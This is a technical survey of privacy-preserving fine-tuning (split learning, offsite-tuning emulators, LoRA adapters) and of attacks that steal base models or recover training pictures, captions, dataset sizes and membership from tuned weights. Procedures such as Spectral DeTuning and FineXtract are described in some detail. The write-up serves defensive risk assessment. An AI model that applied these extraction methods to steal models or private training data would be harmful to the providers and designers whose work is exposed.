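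An attacker may not need to see inside a model to copy it. In *StolenLoRA*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) copied image classifiers by sending them 10,000 generated pictures and recording the outputs. The best copy built on the same base model reached 96.6% of the original's accuracy, and the best built on a different base model reached 76.1%. A studio that let clients use its tuned model would face a similar risk, although this experiment did not cover image generators.

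### One adapter at the cut

A designer can reveal less by putting one adapter at the cut between the device's layers and the server's. Okada and Nishio (2026), in *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing*, describe a system of this kind called SALT. The device runs its layers to get activations z, then a small network S calculates a correction:

z′ = z + S(z)

The device sends only z′, which is the same size as z. The layers on both sides stay fixed, so the designer can personalise a model without access to its weights. This method requires one exchange per input, whereas PrivateLoRA requires one at every adapted layer.

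Okada and Nishio tested SALT on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. They took a model trained on ten kinds of object and adapted it for a user who needed only five. Accuracy rose from 88.1% to 93.8%, compared with 92.4% when they retrained the device's own layers. They estimated that training the adapter was also about 65% faster than retraining those layers. The adapter has about 443,000 weights.

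SALT protects the adapter better than PrivateLoRA does because the server receives z′ without z. The provider cannot match the adapter's inputs with its outputs unless it obtains z some other way. For example, if it recognised a picture, perhaps because the designer later published it, and had a copy of the device's layers, it could calculate z and subtract it from z′. Since the adapter applies the same small filters across the whole picture, even one known picture would supply many examples for training a copy of the adapter.

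The adapter does not hide the input image from an attacker who can see the activations. Okada and Nishio tried to reconstruct inputs from the activations, assuming an attacker without access to S. Without added noise, the reconstructions scored about 0.5 for structural similarity, whether or not the device used SALT. They state that SALT does not provide privacy by itself. The server also uses the labels to calculate the error during training, so keeping them private would require a U-shaped split.

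These experiments used a model that classifies tiny photographs. A single correction may be enough to recognise five kinds of object but not to teach an image generator a new drawing style.

Xia and colleagues go further and never return the adapter's results to the base model. In their system, the user runs a public base model and a company holds the private adapter, which works on encrypted activations. For a designer, the roles would be reversed, and the server would run the base model and send activations to the device, where the adapter would produce the final result.

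The server would then receive no output from the adapter during the calculation, but it would still need the input. During generation, the device would also have to send back each chosen word or partly finished picture, so the adapter's influence would still reach the server.

One-way traffic also reduces accuracy, more on some tasks than on others. Using LoRA, Xia and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 97.31% to 95.84% on pictures of ten kinds of object. On photographs of house numbers, which differ more from the objects the base model had learned, it fell from 91.81% to 63.17%. On other tasks, they recovered some of the lost accuracy with a new adapter that can compare different parts of a picture.

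### Hiding the labels from a fine-tuning service

P3EFT (privacy-preserving parameter-efficient fine-tuning) keeps the training labels private but gives the server both the inputs and the adapter's weights. Zmushko, Mansurov and colleagues designed it for providers that let customers tune a model through an API (*Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training*, 2024). PrivTuner, one of the methods that Xie and colleagues attacked, is a separate system based on encryption that uses the same abbreviation.

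The customer makes two kinds of request. In a "forward" request, the customer sends an input and the current adapter weights, and the server returns activations. The customer uses the private label to calculate an error, then sends the error's gradient with respect to those activations in a "backprop" request. The server returns the gradient for the adapter's weights, which the customer uses to update them.

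In ordinary tuning, the gradients give the labels away because examples with the same label form a cluster. P3EFT hides each gradient g by splitting it into misleading parts:

g = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂

Suppose the real gradient is (3, −1). The customer could send (5, 2) and (7, 5) and keep secret the multipliers 2 and −1, which recover the gradient: 2 × (5, 2) − (7, 5) = (3, −1). The server processes both vectors, and the customer combines the results with the same multipliers. This gives exactly the same result as processing the real gradient, because the server's calculation is linear for a fixed input and adapter.

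The activations can reveal labels too, so the customer trains two adapters and mixes their results with secret random weights. An extra training penalty discourages either adapter from revealing the labels by itself.

Zmushko and colleagues tested P3EFT on LLaMA 2, which they tuned to classify reviews as positive or negative. The best attack scored 99.3 against ordinary tuning and 68.9 against P3EFT; random guessing would score about 50. The model's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 95.8%. With another model and a task with three possible answers, P3EFT reduced the attack score from 91.5 to 37.4, close to chance, but accuracy fell by five percentage points.

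A server that receives the adapter after every update can also compare two versions to estimate the gradient the customer tried to hide. Zmushko and colleagues suggest using a different server for each step or adding noise to the weights.

P3EFT is useful when the inputs are public and only the labels are secret, as when a bank adds its own records to public social media profiles. A designer usually needs to keep the inputs secret. When a language model is trained to generate text, hiding the labels achieves little because the input text already contains nearly all of them. When an image model is trained, the label is the noise added to the picture, and the server can estimate that noise from the model's output and use the estimate to clean up the picture. The server also has both adapters, though it would need the secret mixing weights to combine them as the designer does.

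### Sending the base model to the adapter

The adapter's results give the server no information if they never leave the device. *LIELLA* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping them there by sending the base model's weights to the device as they are needed. The server broadcasts the weights, W, as pulses of light. The device adjusts the light using its private input, x, and a detector adds up the result, so the device gets Wx without storing W. It then adds the adapter's correction itself.

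The server sends the same signal to everyone and receives no activations, gradients or adapter results. This removes the leaks in PrivateLoRA and in two earlier systems, Petals and DLoRA, which Huang and colleagues criticise for exposing intermediate results to the server.

In a noise-free simulation, a tuned 1.1-billion-parameter model classified reviews as positive or negative with 87.7% accuracy. The device needed about 7.5 MiB of memory to run the model, whereas storing its weights would take about 2 GiB. But the system was only simulated, and it requires special optical hardware. An ordinary connection would be far too slow. The weights take up 2.2 GB at 16-bit precision, so a 100-megabit-per-second connection would need almost three minutes to deliver them for each token.

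LIELLA also assumes that the base model is public. A provider with a closed model would have little reason to use LIELLA, because a customer could measure the incoming light and reconstruct the weights.

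## Tuning on a compressed copy of the base model

PrivateLoRA leaks because the adapter and the base model run on different machines and exchange results at every layer. A designer with a copy of the base model in the studio would not need those exchanges, but a provider with a closed model won't supply one. *Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) proposed a compromise in which the provider sends a smaller, weaker copy, called an emulator, and the designer tunes an adapter against it. During training, no private material, activations or gradients cross the network. But afterwards the provider normally receives the finished adapter and every later prompt.

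### Training in the studio

In this method, the adapter is a few complete layers of the base model. Xiao and colleagues divide a language model into three parts:

M = A₁ → E → A₂

A₁ is the first two layers, A₂ is the last two, and E is everything in between. The provider compresses E into an emulator, E*, usually by dropping layers at regular intervals. To keep k of the m middle layers, it keeps those numbered:

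i_j = j × (m − 1) / (k − 1), rounded down, for j = 0, 1, …, k − 1

For example, the language model OPT-1.3B has 24 layers, so its middle has 20. If the provider keeps eight of those, they are numbers 0, 2, 5, 8, 10, 13, 16 and 19. If it has enough computing power, the provider then trains these eight layers to imitate the full middle on public text. This step, called distillation, reduces the average of ‖E*(x) − E(x)‖², where x is the output of A₁.

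The provider sends A₁, E* and A₂ to the designer, who trains A₁ and A₂ on private material while E* stays fixed. Gradients pass back through the emulator E* to A₁, so A₁ learns roughly what it would have learned in the full model. The designer returns the tuned A₁ and A₂, and the provider puts them around the original E. Xiao and colleagues call the result the plug-in model.

The designer can also add LoRA to the four outer layers and train only the LoRA weights. With GPT2-XL (1.6 billion parameters), this cut the number of trained weights from 123 million to 410,000 without reducing quality. Training needed 7.2 GB of memory, compared with 17.1 GB for LoRA on the full model and 39.9 GB for tuning every weight. Very large models would still be a problem, as Xiao and colleagues note that an emulator with a third of the middle layers of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) would be huge.

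### When the plug-in model is worth having

Xiao and colleagues set three conditions for success. The plug-in model must beat the untuned full model, because otherwise tuning has no benefit. It must also beat the tuned emulator, or the customer could keep the emulator and stop paying the provider. It should also perform nearly as well as a full model tuned in the ordinary way.

The table gives the average percent accuracy on eight question-answering benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues distilled the emulators for the two smaller models but lacked the computing power to distill them for the larger ones.

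| Model | Untuned full model | Tuned emulator | Plug-in model | Full model, tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.6 billion parameters) | 41.9 | 45.4 | 48.3 | 49.9 |
| OPT-1.3B | 42.5 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 48.4 | 35.6 | 53.0 | Not measured |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 46.0 | 42.0 | 52.1 | Not measured |

All four models met the first two conditions on every benchmark. With the smaller models, though, the tuned emulator also beat the untuned full model, so the customer had a useful model without going back to the provider.

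Other researchers had less success with the method. *PEMA* (Kim, Kim and Bak, 2023) used it to tune a 1.3-billion-parameter model to translate English into German, but the score for overlap with human translations fell from 9.55 before tuning to 7.65 after. *EMLoC* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tried undistilled emulators with an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about pictures. With an emulator about half the size of the full model, the plug-in model did worse than the untuned model on four of seven benchmarks.

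Xiao and colleagues also tested two image-recognition models with a billion parameters each. The plug-in models did well, but beat the tuned emulators by less than 0.4 percentage points on average. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too easy for a large model to have much advantage. A designer with a similarly easy task could use the emulator alone and never send the provider an adapter or a prompt.

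### A better teacher is a better copy

The provider wants the emulator to train the adapter well but perform badly by itself. These aims conflict because a perfect emulator would give perfect gradients but would also be the whole base model.

Distillation improves the plug-in model but weakens the provider's protection. Xiao and colleagues tuned GPT2-XL on Wikipedia text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Without distillation, the plug-in model scored 19.69, barely better than the untuned model's 20.44, and the emulator scored 30.48. With distillation, the plug-in model scored 14.94 and the emulator 17.64, so the gap meant to protect the provider shrank from 10.79 to 2.70.

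*ScaleOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) uses a more careful method to choose which layers to remove. It repeatedly replaces half the layers with small substitute networks and measures the error. When one combination has a lower error than others, it raises the importance scores of the layers kept in that combination. The provider then uses the most important layers as the adapter and replaces the least important ones with trained substitutes.

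This made the emulator almost too good. With GPT2-XL, the tuned emulator scored 48.5 on the eight benchmarks, slightly more than the plug-in model in the original method. ScaleOT therefore also compresses the emulator's remaining layers by replacing their attention matrices with lower-rank approximations, which damage the emulator's answers more than the gradients. The emulator's score fell to 45.0, while the plug-in model's fell only from 50.1 to 49.3.

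Yao and colleagues call the effect on the plug-in model negligible, but it was larger with LLaMA-7B, where the score fell from 61.2 to 58.2. That was still well above the original method's 54.1 without distillation.

The group's next system writes the conflict as a single objective. In Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, the provider looks for the compression that minimises:

(plug-in loss − full-tuning loss) − λ × (emulator loss − plug-in loss)

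The first part measures how much quality the customer loses by training on an emulator, and the second measures how far the emulator falls short of the plug-in model. The number λ sets how much weight the provider gives the second part. Calculating both parts directly for every possible compression would take too long, so GradOT estimates how much each change to the weights would alter the gradients and how much it would increase the error. It gives priority to changes that increase the error but have little effect on the gradients. GradOT needs no further training, and its emulators keep 60% to 70% of the parameters.

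The table compares these methods on OPT-1.3B, using the same eight benchmarks. The untuned model scored 42.5, and direct tuning reached 49.9.

| Emulator | Tuned emulator | Plug-in model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped layers, no distillation | 43.2 | 46.5 | 3.3 |
| Dropped layers, distillation | 46.6 | 49.0 | 2.4 |
| ScaleOT without rank compression | 47.1 | 50.3 | 3.2 |
| ScaleOT | 46.2 | 49.9 | 3.7 |
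| GradOT | 45.0 | 49.8 | 4.8 |

GradOT's plug-in model was almost as good as ScaleOT's, although its emulator was worse. The conflict between a good plug-in model and a weak emulator is therefore not absolute, because an adapter can learn from an emulator that gives poor answers as long as the emulator's gradients point in roughly the right direction. Even so, all five tuned emulators beat the untuned base model.

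### Stealing the base model

The gap measures how well a customer does with the emulator as supplied, but a thief could try to repair the emulator first. When the provider drops layers without distillation, the remaining layers are exact copies of the originals. In the OPT-6.7B test, the customer would have received 22 of the 32 layers unchanged and would have needed substitutes only for the ten missing layers.

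ScaleOT suggests how a thief might make substitutes for the missing layers. In its method, the provider trains substitute networks on next-word prediction using public text, and trains only 1% to 2% as many parameters as the full model has. A thief's substitutes might work less well, because the provider has the original layers during training and a thief would not.

Two customers could also combine their emulators. If one received eight of OPT-1.3B's 20 middle layers and the other received ten, the rounding rule above would give them 12 distinct layers in total. A provider could prevent this by always sending the same layers, or make it harder by distilling each emulator separately.

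These attacks are hypothetical. Xiao and colleagues say future research should investigate whether someone could reconstruct the full model from the emulator and adapter. *ScaleOT* and *GradOT* report the performance gap but do not report any attempt to steal the model. Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, count how many layers the provider shares and leave the risk from the emulator to later work.

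Research on stealing models through an API gives some reason to distrust the gap as a measure of safety. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, copied a mathematical ability from a Qwen3 model using only its outputs. One copy closed 99% of the measured difference between its word probabilities and the original's, yet gained only 56% of the ability. Another, trained on text the original had generated, gained 96%. A copy can therefore look close on one measure and still lack much of the original's ability, so a provider would need to test an emulator on more than the customer's own task. Because outputs alone were enough to copy most of the ability, withholding the emulator would not fully protect a provider that sells access to its model.

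### Recovering the original from several tuned versions

A provider might instead give customers complete models that it has already tuned with LoRA, expecting the original weights to remain secret. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that several such models can reveal the original. Their attack, Spectral DeTuning, works even when the provider has merged each adapter into the base weights:

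W′_i = W + M_i

Here W is an original weight matrix, W′_i is the corresponding matrix in tuned model i, and M_i is that model's adapter, BA. The attacker has only the W′ matrices but knows that every M_i has a low rank. Subtracting W′₂ from W′₁ gives M₁ − M₂, which many pairs of adapters could produce. Each additional model rules out more possibilities.

The attack first uses the average of the tuned matrices as a guess for W. It subtracts this guess from each W′_i and takes the best low-rank approximation of the remainder as an estimate of M_i. It then subtracts each estimate from its tuned matrix and averages the results to get a better guess for W. Repeating these two steps brings the guess closer to W. Starting with a lower rank than the adapters have and raising it gradually speeds up the search.

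Horwitz and colleagues recovered Stable Diffusion 1.5 almost perfectly from five adapters that they downloaded from a public website and merged. Pictures from the recovered model scored 0.009 against the original's on a scale of visual difference where 0 means identical. Averaging the tuned models instead gave a score of 0.482. For the language model Mistral 7B, they needed 8 or 12 tuned versions, depending on the type of tuning. The attack needs no training data and can take less than five minutes on a group of desktop graphics cards. The researchers knew of no defence.

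This matters to a provider only if the original model is secret and several tuned versions leave its servers. Anyone can already download an open-weight model. In ordinary offsite-tuning, the plug-in model stays on the provider's server, so customers don't get the matrices the attack needs. But a provider that delivered a finished model to each of five studios would be at risk if the studios shared their files or a thief collected them. The studios would be at risk too, because an attacker who recovered W could subtract it from each W′_i to get that studio's adapter.

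### Emulators for image generators

Lin and colleagues ran the most relevant test on an image generator, though they wanted to save memory rather than protect privacy. In their method, EMLoC, the user has the full model and makes the emulator from it by replacing every weight matrix W with a low-rank approximation W_E. Every layer remains, so the user can attach LoRA anywhere.

After training, EMLoC corrects the adapter for the difference between the emulator and the full model. Suppose a weight is 5 in the full model and 4 in the emulator, and the adapter learns to add 2. The tuned emulator uses 6, but moving the adapter to the full model without correction would give 7. EMLoC reduces the adapter's contribution to 1, so the full model also uses 6. It applies this correction only to inputs that activate the adapter, and limits the correction's size because large corrections can overwhelm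 what the adapter has learned.

Lin and colleagues used DreamBooth to tune the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev on eight subjects. The emulator reduced memory use from 35.1 GB to 22.9 GB. One score for likeness to the subject fell from 0.652 to 0.615 and another from 0.851 to 0.831, while the score for following the prompt rose from 0.306 to 0.321. The researchers attribute that rise to slower learning, which probably means the adapter had changed the model less.

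A provider could use the same method with a closed image model. It would make the emulator, let the designer train the adapter, and then apply the correction itself, since only the provider has W. Lin and colleagues compressed FLUX with a method that needs no examples. For their tests with questions about pictures, they used a method that adjusts the emulator to 64 of the user's own examples, which a designer would have to upload.

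Lin and colleagues do not report how well the compressed FLUX generates images by itself, which the provider would also want to know. On questions about charts, their half-size emulator scored 57.1%, while the full model with the same adapter scored 84.6%. A similar gap in image quality would reassure a provider, but the image-recognition results above are a reason not to assume one.

### Tuning without an emulator

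PEMA, which Kim and colleagues developed for language models, needs no emulator. The designer sends prompts to the provider, which runs the full model and returns the last layer's activation for each word. The designer stores each activation with the word that should come next and trains a small adapter to predict that word, without sending the correct answers to the provider.

When the designer uses the model, PEMA mixes the adapter's predictions with the provider's:

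P = λ P_adapter + (1 − λ) P_base

The adapter's share, λ, shrinks as the sentence continues, so the adapter sets the style and the base model keeps the sentence coherent. With a starting setting of 0.7, the share begins at about 0.49 (0.7²) and falls to about 0.12 (0.35²) when the sentence is half as long as the input.

Training PEMA with a 1.3-billion-parameter model took 478 MB of memory, about a tenth of what LoRA needed. PEMA scored 12.87 on the translation test, compared with 7.65 for offsite-tuning. With a 30-billion-parameter model, PEMA raised the score from 18.22 to 19.22 and used 1.9 GB of memory.

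For a designer, though, PEMA lacks the main privacy benefit of offsite-tuning. The provider reads the training prompts, and during later use it also receives each chosen word. Like P3EFT, PEMA suits someone whose inputs are less sensitive than the answers. The provider also has to share the base model's output layer, which the designer needs to turn activations into words. Kim and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that companies with closed models don't currently share that layer.

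### How offsite-tuning compares with split learning

Shi and colleagues compared offsite-tuning with split learning and with a combination of the two. In the combination, the designer trains with an emulator but keeps the trained outer layers. To use the model, the designer runs those layers locally and sends activations to the provider's middle layers, as in a U-shaped split. The provider therefore never receives the adapter or a readable prompt.

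The table gives their results for OPT-6.7B, averaged over four question-answering tasks. The untuned model's accuracy was 44.6%. The reconstruction scores are out of 100 and are for the BiSR attack described earlier.

| | Split learning | Offsite-tuning | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.8% | 52.4% | 51.9% |
| Text reconstructed during training | 89 | No messages to attack | No messages to attack |
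| Text reconstructed during use | 87 | 100, since prompts arrive as text | 30 |
| Data exchanged for tuning | 30 to 656 GB | 21.8 GB | 16.8 GB |

Offsite-tuning loses little accuracy and removes the reconstruction risk during training, but it does not protect later prompts. Its traffic depends on the size of the emulator and adapter, whereas split learning sends more data with each additional example. At 100 megabits per second, 21.8 GB takes about half an hour to transfer. A designer training briefly on a few pictures or notes might send less with split learning.

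The low reconstruction score for the combination depends on two extra defences. Shi and colleagues train the designer's layers to make activations less similar to the input, and they store most of the transmitted numbers at lower precision. Both measures make the activations harder to reverse, but the only attacks they tested were versions of BiSR. A stronger attack might recover more, as Fan and Wang's did in their tests.

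The combination also doesn't remove the provider's risk, because the designer still receives an emulator. But the designer doesn't have to return the adapter, whose tuned weights can reveal something about their training material.

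## What fine-tuned weights reveal about their training material

An adapter can leave the studio in several ways, including theft. A designer might upload it to Black Forest Labs for faster generation, return it to a provider after offsite-tuning, send it to a client, or publish it on a sharing site such as Civitai or Hugging Face. In Yao's split ControlNet system, the trained weights are on the server from the start.

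The adapter's weights are learned from the designer's pictures, but the file doesn't contain the pictures themselves. Someone who has the file can imitate the designer's style without any attack. They can often find out what subject the adapter draws, and may be able to check whether a particular picture was in the training set. Recovering a training picture is harder, and rarely works with a style adapter.

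### Style needs no attack

A designer can't stop an adapter from giving away their style, because an adapter that didn't carry the style would be useless.

A rival who uses a designer's adapter to draw a lighthouse may get a picture that looks like the designer's work but doesn't match any drawing in the archive. A recovered training picture could instead expose a client's unreleased coat, including the logo on the sleeve. A designer with a large published portfolio has already made their style public, so a stolen adapter mainly saves an imitator the work of collecting pictures and training on them. If the style is unpublished, losing the adapter may be worse than losing a few sketches.

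A thief who finds an unlabelled adapter may not know what to ask it for, especially if the designer used an invented trigger word. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to work out what to ask for, using only the adapter and the base model. It is meant for moderators of sharing sites, who can't always trust an uploader's description.

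The method relies on the fact that an adapter responds to some inputs more strongly than to others. If ΔW is the change it makes to a weight matrix and z is an input, such as an encoded prompt, the strength of the response is:

‖ΔW z‖² = Σ_j σ_j² (v_j · z)²

Each v_j is a direction the adapter responds to, and the singular value σ_j measures how strongly. For inputs of equal length, the squared response along a direction with σ = 10 is 100 times as large as along a direction with σ = 1.

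Qiu and colleagues' program first searches for prompts that align with the strongest directions, without generating any pictures. It then generates pictures from a shortlist of prompts, with and without the adapter. The best prompt is one whose pictures made with the adapter resemble each other but differ clearly from the base model's. A thief could use the same method to discover that an unlabelled file makes the model generate pictures of a particular chair.

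Files of fine-tuned weights often include information about the training material. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) examined 63,288 shared image adapters. About 21% came from training software that writes a detailed header into the file, including information about the dataset and how often each caption and trigger word appeared. A designer should delete this header before sharing an adapter.

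### Steering generation back to the training pictures

*Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2025) presents FineXtract, a method intended to recover the training pictures themselves by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning.

Tuning makes a model more likely to generate pictures like the ones in the training set. Wu and colleagues approximate the change as a mixture:

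p_tuned(x) ∝ p_base(x)^(1−λ) × q(x)^λ

Here p_base and p_tuned give the probability that each model generates a picture x, and q describes the private training pictures. λ is between 0 and 1 and grows as training continues. When λ is 0, the model has not changed, and when it is 1, the model generates only pictures that fit the training set.

A diffusion model's noise prediction shows how to change a noisy picture to make it more probable. Under this approximation, the tuned model's prediction is therefore a weighted average of the base model's prediction and the one that would lead to the training pictures. The attacker can calculate the first two and solve for the third:

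ε_q = ε_tuned + (w − 1)(ε_tuned − ε_base), where w = 1/λ

Suppose λ is 0.5, so w is 2. If the base model predicts 0.2 for one number in the latent and the tuned model predicts 0.5, the attacker uses 0.5 + (0.5 − 0.2), or 0.8. The tuned model's 0.5 is halfway between 0.2 and 0.8, as the mixture requires. Repeating this at every step moves the image beyond what the tuned model would normally produce and towards its training material.

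The attacker doesn't know λ and has to choose w by trial. If w is too low, the guidance is weak, and if it is too high, the pictures become unrealistic.

Attackers get much better results if they know the training caption, c. Image generators already use a technique called classifier-free guidance to follow prompts more closely. It compares the model's prediction with the prompt to its prediction without one, then exaggerates the difference. FineXtract takes the prediction with the caption from the tuned model and the prediction without it from the base model:

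ε = ε_tuned(c) + (w′ − 1)(ε_tuned(c) − ε_base) + k ε_base

The last term is a small correction. Wu and colleagues' derivation implies that k should not be negative, but −0.02 usually worked best in their tests, which suggests the approximation is rough. They set w′ to 3 for fully fine-tuned models and 5 for LoRA models.

### Choosing among the generated pictures

Random starting noise makes each generated picture different, so FineXtract generates 50 pictures for every training image and looks for ones that recur. It compares each pair using SSCD, a score designed to detect copied images, and links the pairs that score above a threshold. It then raises the threshold until there are as many groups of pictures all linked to one another as there are training images. It keeps the picture in each group that is most similar to the rest.

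Wu and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For style, they fine-tuned separate models on 20 artists from the WikiArt painting collection, with ten pictures per artist. For objects, they used 30 subjects from the DreamBooth collection, with four to six pictures each. They also attacked ten models that other people had published on Hugging Face together with the training pictures.

A training picture counted as recovered if its SSCD similarity to an extracted picture was above 0.7, or above 0.6 under a looser standard. The table gives the average share of training pictures recovered.

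| Training material | Tuning method | Recovered at 0.7 | Recovered at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings by one artist | Whole network | 6% | 22% |
| Paintings by one artist | LoRA | 1% | 5% |
| One object | Whole network | 25% | 45% |
| One object | LoRA | 4% | 18% |
| Published models | Whole network | 13% | 38% |
| Published models | LoRA | 2% | 11% |

Wu and colleagues report recovering about 20% of images in most cases. This fairly describes some of the results at the looser threshold, but the rate was much lower in the test closest to a designer's style adapter, which used LoRA and one artist's paintings. In that test, they recovered about ten of the 200 pictures at the looser threshold and two at the strict one.

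FineXtract also returns as many pictures as the training set contained. With a style adapter, most would be invented images in roughly the right style, and the attacker would have no sure way to tell which were genuine.

Recovery also depends on the size and variety of the training set. It fell when the set contained many pictures of an artist's work. Mixing paintings and objects in one set lowered recovery at the looser threshold from 55% to 18%, but the model also reproduced its training material much less faithfully. An adapter tuned on a large archive, such as the 100 images Grimes and Harrison used, is probably harder to attack than one tuned on five pictures of a prototype.

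The attack takes little computing time. For an adapter tuned on ten pictures, the attacker has to generate 500 pictures. This takes half an hour at the 3.6 seconds per picture that Wu and colleagues measured on a data-centre graphics card, plus the time for clustering.

### How an attacker gets the caption

FineXtract needs the base model, the tuned weights and usually the caption. A provider that receives an adapter has the first two. If it also generates pictures with the adapter, it probably has most of the caption, because the designer has to type the trigger word in every prompt. Under the DreamBooth format, the caption may be little more than that word and a class such as "coat".

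Other attackers may have to recover the caption from the weights. In many tuned image models, the first layer to change is one that multiplies the encoded caption by a weight matrix. If every picture has the same one-word caption with embedding e₀, each basic training step changes each row of that matrix by a multiple of e₀. The total change therefore responds most strongly to e₀ itself:

e₀ = the e that maximises ‖(W_tuned − W_base) e‖

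The search compares embeddings of equal length. Real captions have several words, and common training methods don't follow this rule exactly, so Wu and colleagues looked for the main direction across many layers and then searched for real words that matched it. The process took about two minutes per caption. They recovered "henri paintings matisse" for the caption "art style of Fauvism henri matisse".

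In tests with four artists and fully fine-tuned models, FineXtract recovered 35% of the paintings at the looser threshold with the full caption, 15% with a three-word recovered caption and none with an empty one. Very long captions were harder to recover. All the captions in these tests named famous artists, who were probably already in the base model's training data. An invented trigger word such as "tjtoy" might be harder to recover.

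### Recovering the subject from the weights alone

*Risks When Sharing LoRA Fine-Tuned Diffusion Model Weights* (Yao, 2024) presents an attack that needs neither the caption nor the trigger word. A second network, an encoder, takes the LoRA weights as input and produces a substitute for the encoded prompt.

The attacker trains the encoder on public pictures. In each round, the attacker picks several pictures of one person or object, tunes a LoRA adapter on them and feeds the adapter's weights to the encoder. The tuned model uses the encoder's output, in place of a prompt, to predict the noise in those pictures, and the attacker adjusts the encoder to reduce the error. After 100,000 steps, the attacker feeds the encoder a stolen adapter and uses its output to generate a picture.

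For faces, Yao trained the encoder on 5,000 people from a public collection and attacked adapters tuned on other people. A face-recognition network identified the right person in 99% of the pictures the attack produced. It did equally well on pictures that the tuned models generated with the correct trigger word. Two earlier attacks, which search for training images that would produce the observed weights, scored about 1%.

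For objects, Yao trained the encoder on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The recovered pictures had a similarity of 0.86 to the private ones, compared with 0.88 for pictures made with the trigger word.

Yao counts the attack as successful if the new picture shows the same person or object, even in a different pose. The attack makes the adapter draw its subject rather than return the original photograph. This would still be serious for a designer who had tuned an adapter on photographs of an unreleased chair, since the attacker would learn what the chair looks like.

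The attacker needs public pictures of a similar kind, and an encoder that fits the base model and the arrangement of LoRA matrices. Yao's adapters all used the same rank and training procedure, so other settings might need a new encoder. The experiments did not cover drawing styles. Adding noise during training stopped the attack only when it also spoiled the tuned model (see the next section).

### Counting the pictures

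The clustering step in FineXtract requires the number of training pictures, which an attacker may not know. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana and colleagues, 2024) reports that an attacker can get a good estimate from the adapter. The singular values of its weight changes tend to be larger when the training set is smaller. The paper's explanation is that a model overfits a small set sooner, fitting those particular pictures too closely.

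The DSiRe method estimates how many pictures the stolen adapter was trained on by comparing it with adapters that the attacker has trained on sets of known size. For each of the 132 adapted layers, it finds the known adapter with the most similar singular values and takes that adapter's number of pictures as an estimate. The final result is the most common estimate across the layers.

| Possible sizes | Correct answers | Average error |
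|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 69% | 0.36 pictures |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 | 86% | 1.48 pictures |
| 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 | 92% | 42 pictures |

DSiRe can only choose a dataset size that appears in its own examples, so it could not have returned 37 in the second test. The attacker's adapters also used the same training recipe as the target adapters. In the standard tests they shared the same random seed too, and varying it reduced accuracy by about four percentage points. A real attacker would have to guess more of the designer's settings.

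The designer can defend against this simply by flipping pictures horizontally during training, which adds variety. In the second test, flipping reduced the attack's accuracy from 86% to 60%. It doesn't suit every archive, because it reverses lettering and moves a logo to the other sleeve.

### Checking whether a picture was in the set

A membership inference attack tests whether a model was trained on a picture or text that the attacker already has. A client might use one to check whether a studio had trained on a confidential commission, or a rival might use one to confirm that a leaked sketch was genuine.

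Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, tested 15 such attacks on language models with LoRA adapters. The simplest rely on the fact that a model usually makes smaller errors on text it was trained on. Some text is easy to predict anyway, so the researchers also measured the error of the base model:

score = error of the base model − error of the tuned model

Suppose the tuned model has an error of 2.0 on each of two sentences. If the base model's error was 2.1 on the first and 3.5 on the second, tuning reduced the error far more on the second, which is therefore more likely to be training text. Anyone who can use an adapter already needs the base model, so an attacker can make this comparison with little extra work.

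Ran and colleagues report the results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct identifications against false alarms. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen training item scores higher than a randomly chosen outside item. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

They tuned Llama 2 for three passes through 8,000 to 10,000 texts, a cautious setting meant to avoid overfitting. The best attack, which concentrates on the words the model found hardest to predict, had these scores:

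| Training text | Without the base model | With the base model |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.735 | 0.765 |
| Conversations with chatbots | 0.687 | 0.721 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.689 | 0.775 |

An AUC of 0.775 means that, given one training question and one outside question, the attack would rank them correctly about 78% of the time. After ten passes, the best scores approached 1.

Designers who tune image models usually make many more passes over their training data than a cautious setting for language models would, so that setting is a poor guide to an image adapter's risk. Ruiz and colleagues' 1,000 steps on five pictures, for example, amount to about 200 passes. *Privacy-Preserving Low-Rank Adaptation against Membership Inference Attacks for Latent Diffusion Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on ordinary LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The attacks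 correctly identified whether a picture was in the training data 82% of the time for Pokémon pictures and 92% for a small set of faces, where guessing would give about 50%.

An average can hide how confident an attacker could be about a single picture. Luo and colleagues also tested the attack with false alarms limited to 5% of the pictures not used in training. It then identified 81% of the faces in the small training set but only about 4% of the Pokémon pictures, which is no better than chance.

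Using LoRA instead of tuning every weight reduces the leak, at least in language models. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the attack's AUC fell from 0.850 to 0.528 for a model that generates text by filling in masked words. But the model's perplexity also rose from 12.04 to 13.27, meaning it predicted text slightly worse, so part of the privacy gain may have come from learning less. *JUMP* (2026), a later attack on the same kind of model, used the base model for comparison and reached an AUC of up to 0.675 with LoRA and 0.938 with full tuning.

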